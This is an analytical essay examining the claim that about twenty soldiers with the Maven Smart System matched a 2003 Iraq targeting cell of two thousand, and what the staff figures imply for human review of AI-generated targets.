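# Claims of staff reductions from AI-enabled targeting and planning cells, and the capacity left for human review

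## How a targeting cell works and what its reviewers check

A targeting cell is the group in a military headquarters that finds, checks, prioritises and assigns targets for attack. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a case study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that about twenty soldiers using AI-enabled software in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had matched a 2003 cell with more than two thousand staff. How much checking so few people can give each of the software's recommendations is partly a matter of arithmetic, but the arithmetic means little without knowing what a check involves, because "a human reviews every target" can describe several quite different jobs.

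### Maven Smart System and Scarlet Dragon

The software is Maven Smart System (MSS), the best-known product of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The data-analytics company Palantir is the main contractor. Probasco classifies MSS as a decision-support system, one that informs or recommends while a person formally decides.

The corps developed MSS through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a table-top exercise in the basement of the corps headquarters and now takes place three times a year, according to St Clair (2025), in *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*. Soldiers begin with simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a digest of a Bloomberg report, describes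 an evening in 2020 when a program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers judged that the program was right, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

Use of MSS has since spread beyond the corps. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, put the number of active users at 20,000 in May 2025. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, extrapolates to roughly 80,000 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office now runs the programme, under an Army colonel whose appointment DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

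### One vehicle, from detection to damage assessment

Suppose a satellite photographs a large vehicle, possibly a missile launcher, beside a road. In CSET's list of steps, the cell has to find, identify and locate the vehicle, then check that it is a lawful and valid target. If it is, the cell prioritises it, assigns it to a firing unit and fires. Analysts then assess the damage.

Under *Army Targeting* (2023), the U.S. Army's manual on the subject, the commander approves three things before collection begins: a list of the targets whose loss would most help the plan, standards for how accurate and timely a report must be, and a matrix that guides the attack. A collection manager on the intelligence staff then directs sensors to the places where such targets may appear.

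Analysts used to find the vehicle by searching whole images, but there were never enough analysts. A technology chief at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. In MSS, computer vision (software that recognises objects in pictures) searches first and puts a yellow box around the vehicle. MSS also merges feeds, so an analyst can view drone video or radar of the same spot on the same map. The installation at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

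An intelligence analyst then identifies the object by accepting or rejecting the box, and these verdicts also help correct the model, as Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer at the corps, explained in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. To locate the vehicle, the staff then need an aimpoint, the single point that the weapon is meant to hit. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine for all US services, the standard aimpoint is a position that a certified analyst has measured in three dimensions. If the vehicle drives off and the sensors lose it, the staff have to locate it again.

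Filtering involves the most people. In Chabrier-Montijo's account, imagery analysts and a field artillery intelligence officer, who links the intelligence staff to the artillery, compare the vehicle with the lists and standards that the commander approved earlier. The staff judge advocate, a military lawyer, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The targeting officer, the technical expert on the process, helps put the case together, and the commander or a delegate approves it.

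The software then handles much of the process. Target Workbench, a tool inside MSS, puts accepted targets in order and sends them to the artillery's own fire-control system. MSS can also propose and rank the aircraft or launchers that might strike, comparing factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. MSS sends the request up the chain of command and the order down to the firing unit. After the strike, it stores the damage assessment, and an intelligence targeting officer recommends whether to strike again. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that people had previously moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives a looser count of "six, eight, ten".

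Since about 2024 MSS has also included large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. In 2026, after the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over limits on Claude's use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. When CSIS published its explainer after that order, MSS was still using Claude, and it was unclear which model would replace it. CSIS describes tools that let an analyst question documents in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and ask for possible courses of action (planning staffs use such models too). This changes the reviewer's job somewhat, because an analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture beneath it, while checking a written answer may mean opening hundreds of records.

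The number of people in a targeting cell depends on where the cell's boundary is drawn. Satellite operators, lawyers and launcher crews all contribute, but most counts would leave out at least some of them. Sorrell, writing for the Army's targeting centre, notes that joint and Army doctrinal publications do not formally define target production cells, the teams that prepare targets in larger headquarters. The Kentucky National Guard describes a fires element of five people using Maven in the US air operations centre in Qatar. That count is accurate for the element, but it excludes the rest of the operations centre and the Maven field representative who works alongside the element.

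### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The vehicle by the road is an example of dynamic targeting, which handles targets that emerge during operations, too late for the planned cycle. Deliberate targeting handles targets that the staff chose and vetted beforehand, such as a bridge or a depot. The U.S. Army manual gives a sense of the difference in time. Developing a target may take weeks to months in joint headquarters and potentially minutes to hours in tactical ones.

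Joint doctrine applies the same general standards of diligence to deliberate and dynamic targets, but staff might describe a dynamic target in less detail before striking it. A small group of dynamic targets, called time-sensitive targets, are so fleeting and important that the joint force commander reserves sensors and weapons for them. Only that commander may designate a target as time-sensitive.

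In practice, deliberate and dynamic targeting are hard to separate. In *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, an account of the Army's large command-post exercises, retired brigadier general Odom reports that divisions uniformly drop their deliberate plan on the day and strike whatever they find. They also do not record damage separately for the two kinds of targeting, so they cannot tell which process produced the result.

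The difference between deliberate and dynamic targets matters for any claim about staff numbers. When a cell strikes a deliberate target, other people may have done most of the checking months earlier, and a head count on the day of the strike leaves them out. With a dynamic target, nearly all the checking has to happen in the minutes available, though the commander's standing guidance settles some questions in advance. Readers can therefore infer little about review from a rate of targets per hour unless they know the mix of deliberate and dynamic targets.

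### What there is to check

Doctrine spreads the checks over several stages and several offices. For a machine's recommendation they come down to five questions.

- Is the object what the label says? Joint doctrine calls this positive identification and accepts visual recognition, electronic signals and other physical evidence. The first Scarlet Dragon shows how much can hang on it. As Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* recounts, an algorithm picked out an inflatable tank in satellite imagery and a Marine missile system struck it. On the range that was a success. In a war an inflatable tank is a decoy, and "tank" is the wrong answer.

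- Is the information still current? Vehicles move and buildings change their use. The Army manual tells staffs to revisit their earlier checks as new intelligence arrives or the situation changes. Here speed is a real help: passing the target's data to the shooter took 743 minutes in that first exercise and later less than one, so the picture has far less time to go stale on the way. It does nothing for a record that was already old when it entered the system.

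- Is it a lawful target? A correct label does not settle this. Staff compare the target with the no-strike list, which holds protected places such as hospitals and schools, and with the rules of engagement and the law of war, whose demands on the reviewer are a large subject of their own.

- What harm to civilians should the commander expect? Trained and certified staff estimate it by a set method, but joint doctrine forbids leaving the decision to the numbers alone. Cases above a set threshold go to the secretary of defense or the president. Chabrier-Montijo reports that the corps showed it could complete this referral within two hours in a January 2023 exercise, which is a measure of elapsed time and not of how closely anyone looked.

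- Is the weapon suitable? Specialists match the weapon to the target's size and hardness and to the angle of attack, and the doctrine warns that small changes in these conditions can upset the estimate. The time, distance and fuel comparisons in the Pentagon's public demonstrations of MSS concern getting a weapon to the target. What it does on arrival is a separate calculation.

An analyst who confirms a yellow box has checked only the label. The other questions on this list require other evidence and often other people, and skill with the software does not supply the expertise to answer them. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* reports that Army instructors are developing an eight-hour operator course to teach people to use MSS. The course does not replace certification in estimating civilian harm.

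Even before AI arrived, not every target got the full set of checks. The closest doctrine comes to an independent second look is vetting, in which the intelligence officer has other agencies examine the evidence behind a target. The Army manual excludes legal compliance from vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made vetting optional in 2018, because vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky targets. An unfavourable response does not bind the commander. Review was therefore already scarce when staffs were large, and a fair comparison has to measure the twenty soldiers against that practice rather than against full review of every target.

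### Review and approval

Approval is a formal decision, by someone with authority, to let a strike go ahead. Review is a person's check of a machine's recommendation against evidence, with the power and the time to reject it. The Army's use of the word "validation" blurs this distinction. In joint usage, validation is the stage that ensures a target meets the commander's criteria and complies with the law, but in Army processes it means the commander's approval of a target for a list.

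Usually one person approves a strike and others examine the evidence. A commander who gives approval may never have studied the image and may rely on an analyst, a lawyer and a targeting officer who have. This is ordinary delegation, and it works as long as those people did study it. It fails if the analyst accepts the box marked on the image, assuming that someone senior will weigh the case, and the senior officer approves because the analyst accepted it. The strike then has all its required approvals even though nobody has reviewed the case. A smaller cell has fewer people who might notice this.

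Some lawmakers now treat approving a target and reviewing it as separate duties. A House bill of July 2026 would require human oversight or approval for lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, and would separately require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). In a letter, a coalition that includes the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks that whoever approves a target have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", in effect asking that approval include review.

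CSIS is less concerned, arguing that because people still validate the labels, MSS can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. But having a validation step doesn't ensure its quality, since a reviewer can click quickly after a careful look or without looking at all. An estimate from Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, supports CSIS's view better. He said in March 2026 that before such tools, people spent about 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. This is one man's recollection, and he has a stake in the programme, but even if his estimate is far off, merging the feeds must have freed a good deal of time.

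Commanders can use that time to review targets more closely or to process more of them. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. She also said that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the pace rises. Her figures are for processing capacity and don't show how many targets anyone has checked, but they suggest that much of the gain has gone into volume.

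## The claim that twenty people matched two thousand

Probasco compares twenty people with two thousand in two sentences of a report on another subject. She writes that the corps has shown it can "match the performance" of the cell that handled time-critical targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She says many people consider that cell the most efficient in US military history. She finds it even more impressive that the corps did this with roughly twenty people, whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Neither sentence has an endnote, though the report has 29.

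### How Probasco's team worked

Probasco wanted to know what it took to build MSS, and most of her report concerns leaders, contracts and the companies that wrote the software. She says the details of the system and its use are not her focus, and that publishing them would be inappropriate while the military is operating it. Between June 2023 and February 2024, her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, officials in the Pentagon's intelligence office and contractors. In June 2023 they also attended an interim development exercise, where soldiers and engineers worked together on the next version. She leaves quotations from the interviews unattributed to protect the interviewees.

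Anonymous interviews are a sensible way to find out how people built something. Contractors told the team that some officials saw them as "dirty contractors", which they might not have volunteered under their own names. The interviews are weaker evidence of how well the system performed, because most of the interviewees had helped to build, run or pay for it. Probasco has firmer evidence for another number. She confirms from federal spending records that 21 companies took part in developing MSS, and notes separately that some interviewees put the total as high as 70. She reports no similar check of the two thousand figure.

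Probasco's team had more than interviews to draw on. CSET worked under a memorandum of understanding with the corps and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and the corps shared data from MSS. A contractor, MORSE Corporation, tested the software continuously. General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged the project by the efficiency of its targeting and not by software milestones, so someone presumably measured that efficiency. The comparison may well rest on such a measurement, but if so, CSET did not publish it. The two Pentagon inspector general reports that Probasco cites do not include it either. One evaluates how officials monitored Project Maven's contracts, and the other evaluates the cybersecurity of a network that the contractors used.

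Probasco puts little weight on the figure. In her conclusion, she treats it as an incentive for "future responsible experimentation". In an interview for Federal News Network's *Scarlet Dragon exercises, Maven Smart System paving the way for AI adoption* (2024), she talked about officers who understand contracting and about getting small companies onto military networks. Her lessons on those subjects would hold even if the true ratio were ten to one rather than a hundred to one.

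### What "match the performance" could mean

The most important missing detail is the performance metric. If it is the time from detecting a target to firing on it, twenty people with good software could match any earlier time on a single target, but we would learn very little about how they would cope with fifty at once. If it is the number of targets handled per day, we would need to know how many targets the exercise included and over how many hours. Probasco gives neither a number of targets nor a scenario.

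The comparison is even less clear in her conclusion, where she credits the corps with "an efficiency comparable to the best" in recent US history, with two thousand fewer staff. In its web summary of the report, CSET describes this as "artillery firing efficiency" with "nearly two thousand fewer soldiers", although the 2003 cell sat in the headquarters of an air campaign. Efficiency normally means output divided by input. If the input is people, a cell with the same efficiency and a hundredth of the staff produces a hundredth of the output, which is surely not what CSET intends to claim. The metric is not public, but my best guess is that it is some measure of speed.

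The report also gives no error rate, meaning how often the cell chose something that was not a valid target or missed something that was. A cell that works as fast as an older one but accepts more wrong targets does not match it in the way that matters for review. Probasco does report that soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and that operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. At least some of the people in these exercises were therefore checking the algorithms' output and acting on what they found, but these observations can't be turned into a rate.

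The head counts also use different boundaries, since the twenty people are "in" the corps's cell while the two thousand are people from whom the 2003 cell "benefitted". Counting everyone from whom the corps's cell benefited would add imagery analysts elsewhere, people at the companies that maintained the algorithms, and the field engineers whom Probasco's team saw working beside the soldiers. The 2003 figure might be much smaller if it covered only the people inside the cell. Probasco names no source for the larger number and does not specify whether the twenty are a single shift or the whole cell.

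### What the officers have added

Colonel Joseph O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting and gave Probasco several interviews, is the obvious person to fill these gaps. He has since retired and talks about MSS in public. In 2025 he was a guest on War Room, the Army War College's podcast. The episode notes, which describe him as one of the system's key architects, cover data governance, logistics and the kind of leader such a project needs, but they don't define the two thousand or the metric. Neither do the notes on an episode that the Modern War Institute at West Point recorded with Probasco and her CSET colleague Igor Mikolic-Torreira, although both had direct access to the corps's work.

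O'Callaghan has given a different ratio elsewhere. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya's summary of an investigation by The Economist, he told a podcast about a classified study in which planning a campaign as large as the Iraq War took a tenth as many people with the system. He added that the system has become more capable since then.

The claims of a cut to a tenth and a cut to a hundredth can both be true, because planning a whole war involves many people whose work MSS may barely affect, while a targeting cell does the work the corps designed the software for. The difference matters greatly for review, since a staff of two thousand cut to a tenth leaves two hundred people to share the checking, and one cut to a hundredth leaves twenty. The study behind the claim of a cut to a tenth is classified, so its method is no easier to examine than the corps's.

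Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* is the other source to check, since she interviewed many of the people involved. The figures CSIS takes from it are about speed. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told her that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it five times faster again. Those multiples fit the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day that she has described in interviews. They cannot be converted into a number of staff, because a faster process can mean fewer people, more targets or longer checks.

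### Exercises and combat as evidence

The 2003 cell earned its reputation in a war, while the corps matched it in exercises. Exercise conditions probably made the corps's result look better. The soldiers know there is something to find. In the first Scarlet Dragon, the target stood in the open on Fort Liberty, whose training grounds cover 146,000 acres (about 590 square kilometres), according to OODA Loop. Iraq covers more than 400,000 square kilometres. Probasco writes of practice targets and mentions no opponent who hides launchers or jams the data feeds. Staff can learn the rules of engagement beforehand, and they estimate civilian harm only for practice because no civilians live near the aimpoint.

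The cell had also practiced a lot. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises. Their engineers sat with the soldiers, taught them the software and noted what annoyed them. Few headquarters would go to war with that much help, although Palantir's engineers did accompany the corps on several deployments.

Other conditions may have held the corps back. Its soldiers were using software that kept changing, and they spent part of their time reporting faults. Safety rules on a live-fire range probably delay some shots that a unit in combat would take at once. The version of MSS Probasco describes relied on computer vision and workflow tools, and she does not mention language models. CSIS writes that performance has since improved dramatically and that features still in development in 2024 are now in widespread use. Twenty people with the current system can very likely do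 more than the twenty Probasco described.

An exercise does have one great advantage as evidence, because the organisers know where every target is and can count what the cell missed and what it chose wrongly. In a war, that count may take months of investigation and still be disputed. Scarlet Dragon was therefore a good opportunity to measure errors, but unfortunately the public has the head count and no error figures.

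Reports from combat give the number of targets struck but not the number of staff involved. CSIS reports that the United States used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. But Manson told Tech Policy Press in April 2026 that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI", though Central Command has confirmed that it uses a variety of AI tools. The total also depends on preparation and on how many aircraft and missiles are available. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* explains that the command's intelligence directorate produces a database of thousands of possible targets. The people who built it did much of their work before the first strike, and their number has not been published.

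The number of users also does little to test the claim. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000 in September 2026. The software has not confined the work to a few small cells, but a user may be a logistician or an analyst who opens it once a week.

Combat can also test accuracy, which the published account of the exercises leaves out. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for the claim that Project Maven's AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Many things besides staff size affect those outcomes, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a good result in an exercise will carry over to combat.

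### The one-minute hand-over and the thousand decisions

Two other figures often appear beside the comparison, one of which is the cut in the time taken to hand over target data, from 743 minutes to less than one. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commanding general, gave this figure in a conference talk that Army Times reported in August 2024. He was comparing the corps with its own first attempt, which is an easy baseline to beat, and not with the cell of 2003. The figure also covers only the transfer of data and excludes any time an analyst spent on the target beforehand. The saving is real and mostly clerical, which makes it decent evidence that software can free people for other work.

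The other figure, one thousand decisions an hour, began as a goal. Probasco writes that army leaders want "firing units to make one thousand high-quality decisions" in one hour, which she describes as a new vision. She does not define "high-quality", but she explains that the decisions include choosing and dismissing targets, so a unit could make a thousand of them and fire very few shots. Because "firing units" is plural, the thousand may be a total for several units. If ten units shared it, each would make a hundred decisions an hour.

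Later versions changed who makes the decisions. Army Times attributes to CSET a sentence saying that the system and its soldiers help "a commander" process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, but that sentence is not in Probasco's report. The article's headline describes "small Army teams" probing 1,000 targets per hour, which combines the hoped-for speed with the claim about staff. Probasco never wrote that twenty people would make a thousand decisions an hour. That rate would be alarming, because twenty people sharing the work could give each decision little more than a minute of one person's attention.

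By 2026 some writers were treating the goal as already met. Tom's Hardware, citing The Register, reported that Vice Admiral Whitworth had told a Palantir conference that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations per hour. That rate measures the machine's output and leaves open how many recommendations a person can judge. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, wrote that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had "seemingly confirmed" that the benchmark had been reached. Cooper said that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, but he gave no hourly rate. The 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran come to about 42 an hour, although that figure counts strikes rather than decisions, and the command must have considered targets that it did not hit.

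### From "match" to "required"

The staff comparison changed in similar ways. Palantir used it within three months, on the earnings call transcribed in MarketBeat's *Palantir Technologies Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). CSET returned to it in *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a study of how similar software might help with ammunition supply and air planning. The differences between the wordings below are easy to miss.

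| Source | What the twenty did | What they are compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Probasco, August 2024 | "match the performance" of the 2003 cell | a cell that "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members" |
| Army Times, August 2024 | "managed the same workload" | a cell that "used more than 2,000 staffers" |
| MarketBeat (Palantir's call), November 2024 | "match the performance" | "a 2,000 staff targeting cell" |
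| CSET, 2026 | accomplished the same thing as "a 20-person team" | what "had required a team of 2,000" |
| Vision of Humanity, 2026 | handled an equivalent "targeting workload" | the workload "managed by 2,000 personnel" |

Army Times almost immediately changed the claim from one about performance to one about workload. Readers will take this to mean that the twenty soldiers processed as many targets as the 2003 cell did, but Probasco gives no basis for that. The article adds that the earlier cell covered "a wide area and numerous targets", which makes the supposed achievement larger.

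Probasco's verb "benefitted from" means the two thousand could include people outside the cell, but Palantir's executives put all of them inside it. They also presented the result as something that MSS allows "customers like the 18th Airborne" to do, as if any buyer could expect it. The Stack's headline, *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000*, applied the claim to the whole Pentagon. In March 2026 a Palantir architect, Chad Wahlquist, left out the year as well. In a remark to The Register that *Integrated AI* quotes, he spoke of the 2,000 intelligence officers that "normally we would have", which presented a cell from one campaign more than twenty years earlier as ordinary practice.

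CSIS was more careful and quoted Probasco's two sentences in full. But it introduced them as an "assessment" of the system's impact in the 2023–2024 exercises and as the most striking public measure of its productivity gains. Those descriptions give too much weight to a passing comparison in a report on procurement, though it may still be the most striking public measure because there are so few others.

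*Beyond Targeting* makes the strongest claim, that the work once "required" 2,000 people, and CSET cites only Probasco's report to support it. A headquarters can benefit from 2,000 people without needing them. In wartime it may have more staff than its work demands, and many of them may work on something other than targeting. A planner who reads that a task once required 2,000 people and now takes 20 has a reason to remove the other 1,980. CSET also suggests that software could bring improvements "on par with" the corps's to supply and air planning, which makes the ratio a benchmark for staffs that the exercises never tested.

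Repeating the claim has added very little evidence for it. Army Times, CSIS and CSET each rely on Probasco, and Palantir, which sells the software, offered investors no source of its own. Outsiders can check only the older half of the comparison. The Air Force published a good deal about how it ran the 2003 campaign and how many people took part.

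## Who was counted in 2003, and what they achieved

The United States ran the 2003 air campaign over Iraq from the Combined Air Operations Center (CAOC) at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The staff of Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, the air commander, compiled the campaign's statistics in the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), dated 30 April. It lists 672 people at the centre before the war and 1,966 on 21 March, when the large-scale air strikes began. Those people planned and ran the entire air war. One cell within the centre handled time-sensitive targets. Orban calls it a "25-person team" in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, a wartime article from the air component's public affairs office.

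Probasco's "more than two thousand staff members" therefore looks like a head count of the whole centre, but this is an inference because she names no source. Moseley's staff give a figure for only one wartime day, when the centre had 1,966 people, slightly below her figure. The centre may have grown afterwards, or somebody may have rounded the number up or included analysts at other bases. The staff also counted 1,857 Air Force personnel in command and control across the region, which is another possible basis for her figure.

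The inference would be overturned by a 2003 roster or organisation chart showing two thousand people working on time-sensitive targets, or by a statement from Probasco or the corps that the figure came from some other count. The figure of 25 is also uncertain, because it appears in a single sentence and Orban does not specify whether it covers one shift or all of them. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz 2003) places the specialists who estimated civilian harm on the "Time Sensitive Targeting Team", and they may or may not be among Orban's 25. But even if Orban counted only one shift of three and left out the estimators, the cell would have had only about a hundred people. The equivalent cell for Afghanistan in 2001 had five members, according to *Command in Air War* (Kometer 2007), an Air Force officer's study of who controls aircraft in combat.

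### What the rest of the centre did

That leaves about 1,940 people. Moseley's staff did not break the total down by job, but their statistics show roughly what the work involved. The centre's main product was the air tasking order, the daily schedule that assigns aircraft to missions. Strategists divided the effort among the campaign's objectives. A targeting group merged target nominations from the ground, naval, air and special operations commands into one prioritised list, which other planners turned into a plan of attack.

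Coalition aircraft flew 41,404 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) in 30 days. *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers* (Dudney, 2003) reports that fighters and bombers flew about half, and tankers and transports flew most of the rest. Staff managed an estimated 1,200 airspace restrictions a day and kept aircraft clear of some 750 Tomahawk cruise missiles. The air component also ran 55 search and rescue missions, flew 1,572 patients to treatment and dropped almost 32 million leaflets. The U.S. Air Force credits 32 people just for producing the statistics, more than Orban counts in the time-sensitive cell.

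Some of the 1,940 did help the cell. Orban writes that its members worked with other planners in the centre before any attack was approved. Kometer's account of the five-person cell of 2001 illustrates what this could involve. That cell had a chief, a liaison officer for the Predator drone, a sensor manager and two targeting specialists. Its lawyer worked in another part of the building, and the people who measured aimpoints were in a different building. The five did much of their coordination on foot, collecting signatures on a routing sheet. A count of the cell's own members therefore leaves out some of the people who checked its targets.

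Other helpers worked from other continents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* (2003) describes teams of analysts at bases in Virginia, California, Nevada and Germany, each studying one kind of target or one aspect of the campaign. Staff Sergeant Brandy Hudson, an imagery analyst at Langley in Virginia, had spent nearly four months studying Iraqi airfields when she noticed an anti-aircraft missile system that was missing from pictures taken five hours earlier. Langley called the targeting cell in Saudi Arabia, and a fighter destroyed the system less than an hour after she had spotted it. Hudson found the target and did much of the work to identify it, but she was presumably not counted in either the 25 or the 1,966.

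Specialists had also finished much of the work before the war began. From mid-2002, they compiled a grid map of all of Iraq and numbered every building in Baghdad, so that a soldier calling for a strike could name the right one. Their preparation was part of the reason the people in the cell could decide in minutes.

### Staff time behind each mission

The statistics cover 720 hours, from 19 March to 18 April. In that time the air component carried out 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, of which 102 were against weapons of mass destruction, 50 against Iraqi leaders and 4 against terrorists. It carried out another 686 against what it called dynamic targets. These were mobile or otherwise important targets outside the three reserved categories, and the centre used the same tools on them and diverted aircraft that were already in the air. (Current doctrine uses "dynamic" more broadly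 and includes time-sensitive targets.)

That makes 842 missions, or about 28 a day. If the cell handled them all, its 25 people had 18,000 person-hours over the 720 hours, or about 21 per mission. The same calculation for all 1,966 people in the centre gives 1.4 million person-hours, or about 1,680 per mission, which is nearly eighty times as many only because more people are counted.

Dividing the whole staff's time by 842 missions understates the centre's output, because it directed far more strikes than that. The categories in the Air Force's statistics add up to 19,898 aimpoints struck, and Dudney reaches the same total. It also fits the ratio the staff give elsewhere, of about three munitions dropped for every two aimpoints. At that total, the centre spent about 71 person-hours per aimpoint.

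Nobody worked 720 hours in a month, so accounting for shifts lowers all of these figures. Twelve-hour shifts would halve them to roughly 11 person-hours per mission for the cell, 840 per mission for the centre and 36 per aimpoint. But if Orban's 25 were the number of people on duty at any one time, the cell's figure would stay at 21.

The 11 person-hours do not measure time spent checking. The cell also watched for friendly fire, and it must have looked at many targets that it later dropped, which the Air Force left out of its count. Even so, 11 person-hours is far more time than a cell would have for each decision at the rate of a thousand an hour that army leaders now hope for.

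The figure of 71 is even less informative about review. About 78 percent of the aimpoints (15,592) belonged to close air support and "kill-box interdiction", in which aircraft attack enemy forces within an assigned area. Pilots, or controllers with the ground troops, often found these targets themselves. Kometer describes pilots with bombs left over who asked troops on the radio whether they needed any, then called the centre to clear the attack. Although the centre had almost two thousand people, they usually had no way to determine what the target was, so they could either refuse or trust the pilot and the controller.

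There is weak evidence that staff filtered planned targets. The commands nominated 30,542 aimpoints, and 25,240 reached the prioritised list, about a sixth fewer. The difference is not a count of rejections, because the list contains more aimpoints connected with weapons of mass destruction than the commands had nominated (1,840 against 1,515). Staff must have moved some aimpoints between categories or added them later.

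### The people behind the twenty

The corps's figure should include everyone its cell relied on if the 2003 figure includes everyone in the building. That adds people at at least 21 companies, including ECS Federal, which recruited and managed other contractors. Probasco does not appear to count any of these people among the twenty. It also adds staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which was running the Maven programme when Probasco wrote, and the military and commercial operators of the satellites.  Data labellers, who mark the vehicles and buildings in the images used to train computer vision models, should be included too.

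Probasco gives no head count for any of these groups. As an illustration, if each of the 21 companies had put ten people on the work, the contractors alone would have outnumbered the cell by ten to one. The choice of whom to count could therefore matter a lot on this side of the comparison too.

But counting everyone is unfair in other ways. The 2003 cell also relied on satellite operators and software developers. Its main tool, the Automated Deep Operations Coordination System, had been through a large experiment in 2002, and engineers from the research organisation MITRE had helped to design the centre. A labeller's work also serves more than one target, because every headquarters that runs the model benefits from it. Attributing all the labellers' work to twenty soldiers in one exercise would overstate the labour involved, which is as bad an error as ignoring it. Only a share of their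 time should count, and Probasco does not give the information needed to calculate that share.

Most of this labour does not add to the capacity for human review. Someone who labelled a thousand trucks two years ago cannot check the truck being targeted today, and a tanker planner in 2003 could not check targets either. Review capacity depends on how many people can examine the evidence for a particular target and stop the strike, which is one of the comparisons for which both numbers are missing.

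| Who is counted | Iraq, 2003 | The corps with MSS |
|---|---|---|
| The cell alone | 25 | about 20 |
| The cell, plus everyone elsewhere who checks its targets | more than 25, total unknown | more than 20, total unknown |
| The whole headquarters | 1,966 | not given by Probasco |
| The headquarters, plus outside analysts, developers, labellers and satellite operators | unknown | at least 21 companies, an imagery agency and others, total unknown |
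| The comparison as usually repeated | about 2,000, apparently the whole headquarters | about 20, the cell alone |

If only the cell itself is counted, the corps's cell was about a fifth smaller than the 2003 cell. This is the only like-for-like comparison with a number on both sides, but it is still rough because it compares a month of war with exercises.

### What "most efficient" meant for results

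The 2003 cell was fast. Kometer reports that some of its raids dropped their bombs within 15 minutes of the first tip. Major Alex Koven, who directed the cell's command and control, told Orban that it had got support to special operations teams in two to three minutes. But the fifty missions against Iraqi leaders achieved little.

Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of its December 2003 study *Off Target*, found that none of the fifty strikes killed its intended target. Researchers investigated four of the strikes and found that they had killed 42 civilians. According to *Errors Are Seen in Early Attacks on Iraqi Leaders* (Jehl and Schmitt, 2004), a strike in Basra aimed at General Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali, killed 17, and one in Baghdad aimed at Saddam Hussein killed an estimated 18. The other two killed seven people between them.

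The bombs generally hit where their crews aimed them, but the intelligence on the leaders' locations was poor. US intelligence tracked some leaders through their satellite phones, whose positions were accurate only to within 100 metres, an area of about 31,400 square metres that in a city can hold many homes. Officers looked for informants to confirm the location, and in the cases that Human Rights Watch examined, the informants were wrong. For the strike that opened the war, an informant described Saddam's shelter with an Arabic word that can mean either a bunker or a place of refuge. A CIA officer translated it as "bunker", and the Air Force chose bombs designed to penetrate deep underground, but Moseley later acknowledged that there was no bunker.

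Time pressure also weakened the checks. A Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command had not made adequate estimates of civilian harm for all the leadership strikes because officers believed they had no time. A senior Central Command official said that staff did make estimates for emerging targets, but very quickly. Major General Stanley McChrystal, then at the Joint Staff, similarly said that legal reviews still took place, but much faster. These accounts are compatible if staff did some kind of check, but not always a good one. The headquarters had nearly two thousand people at the time, but its size did not prevent rushed reviews of these targets.

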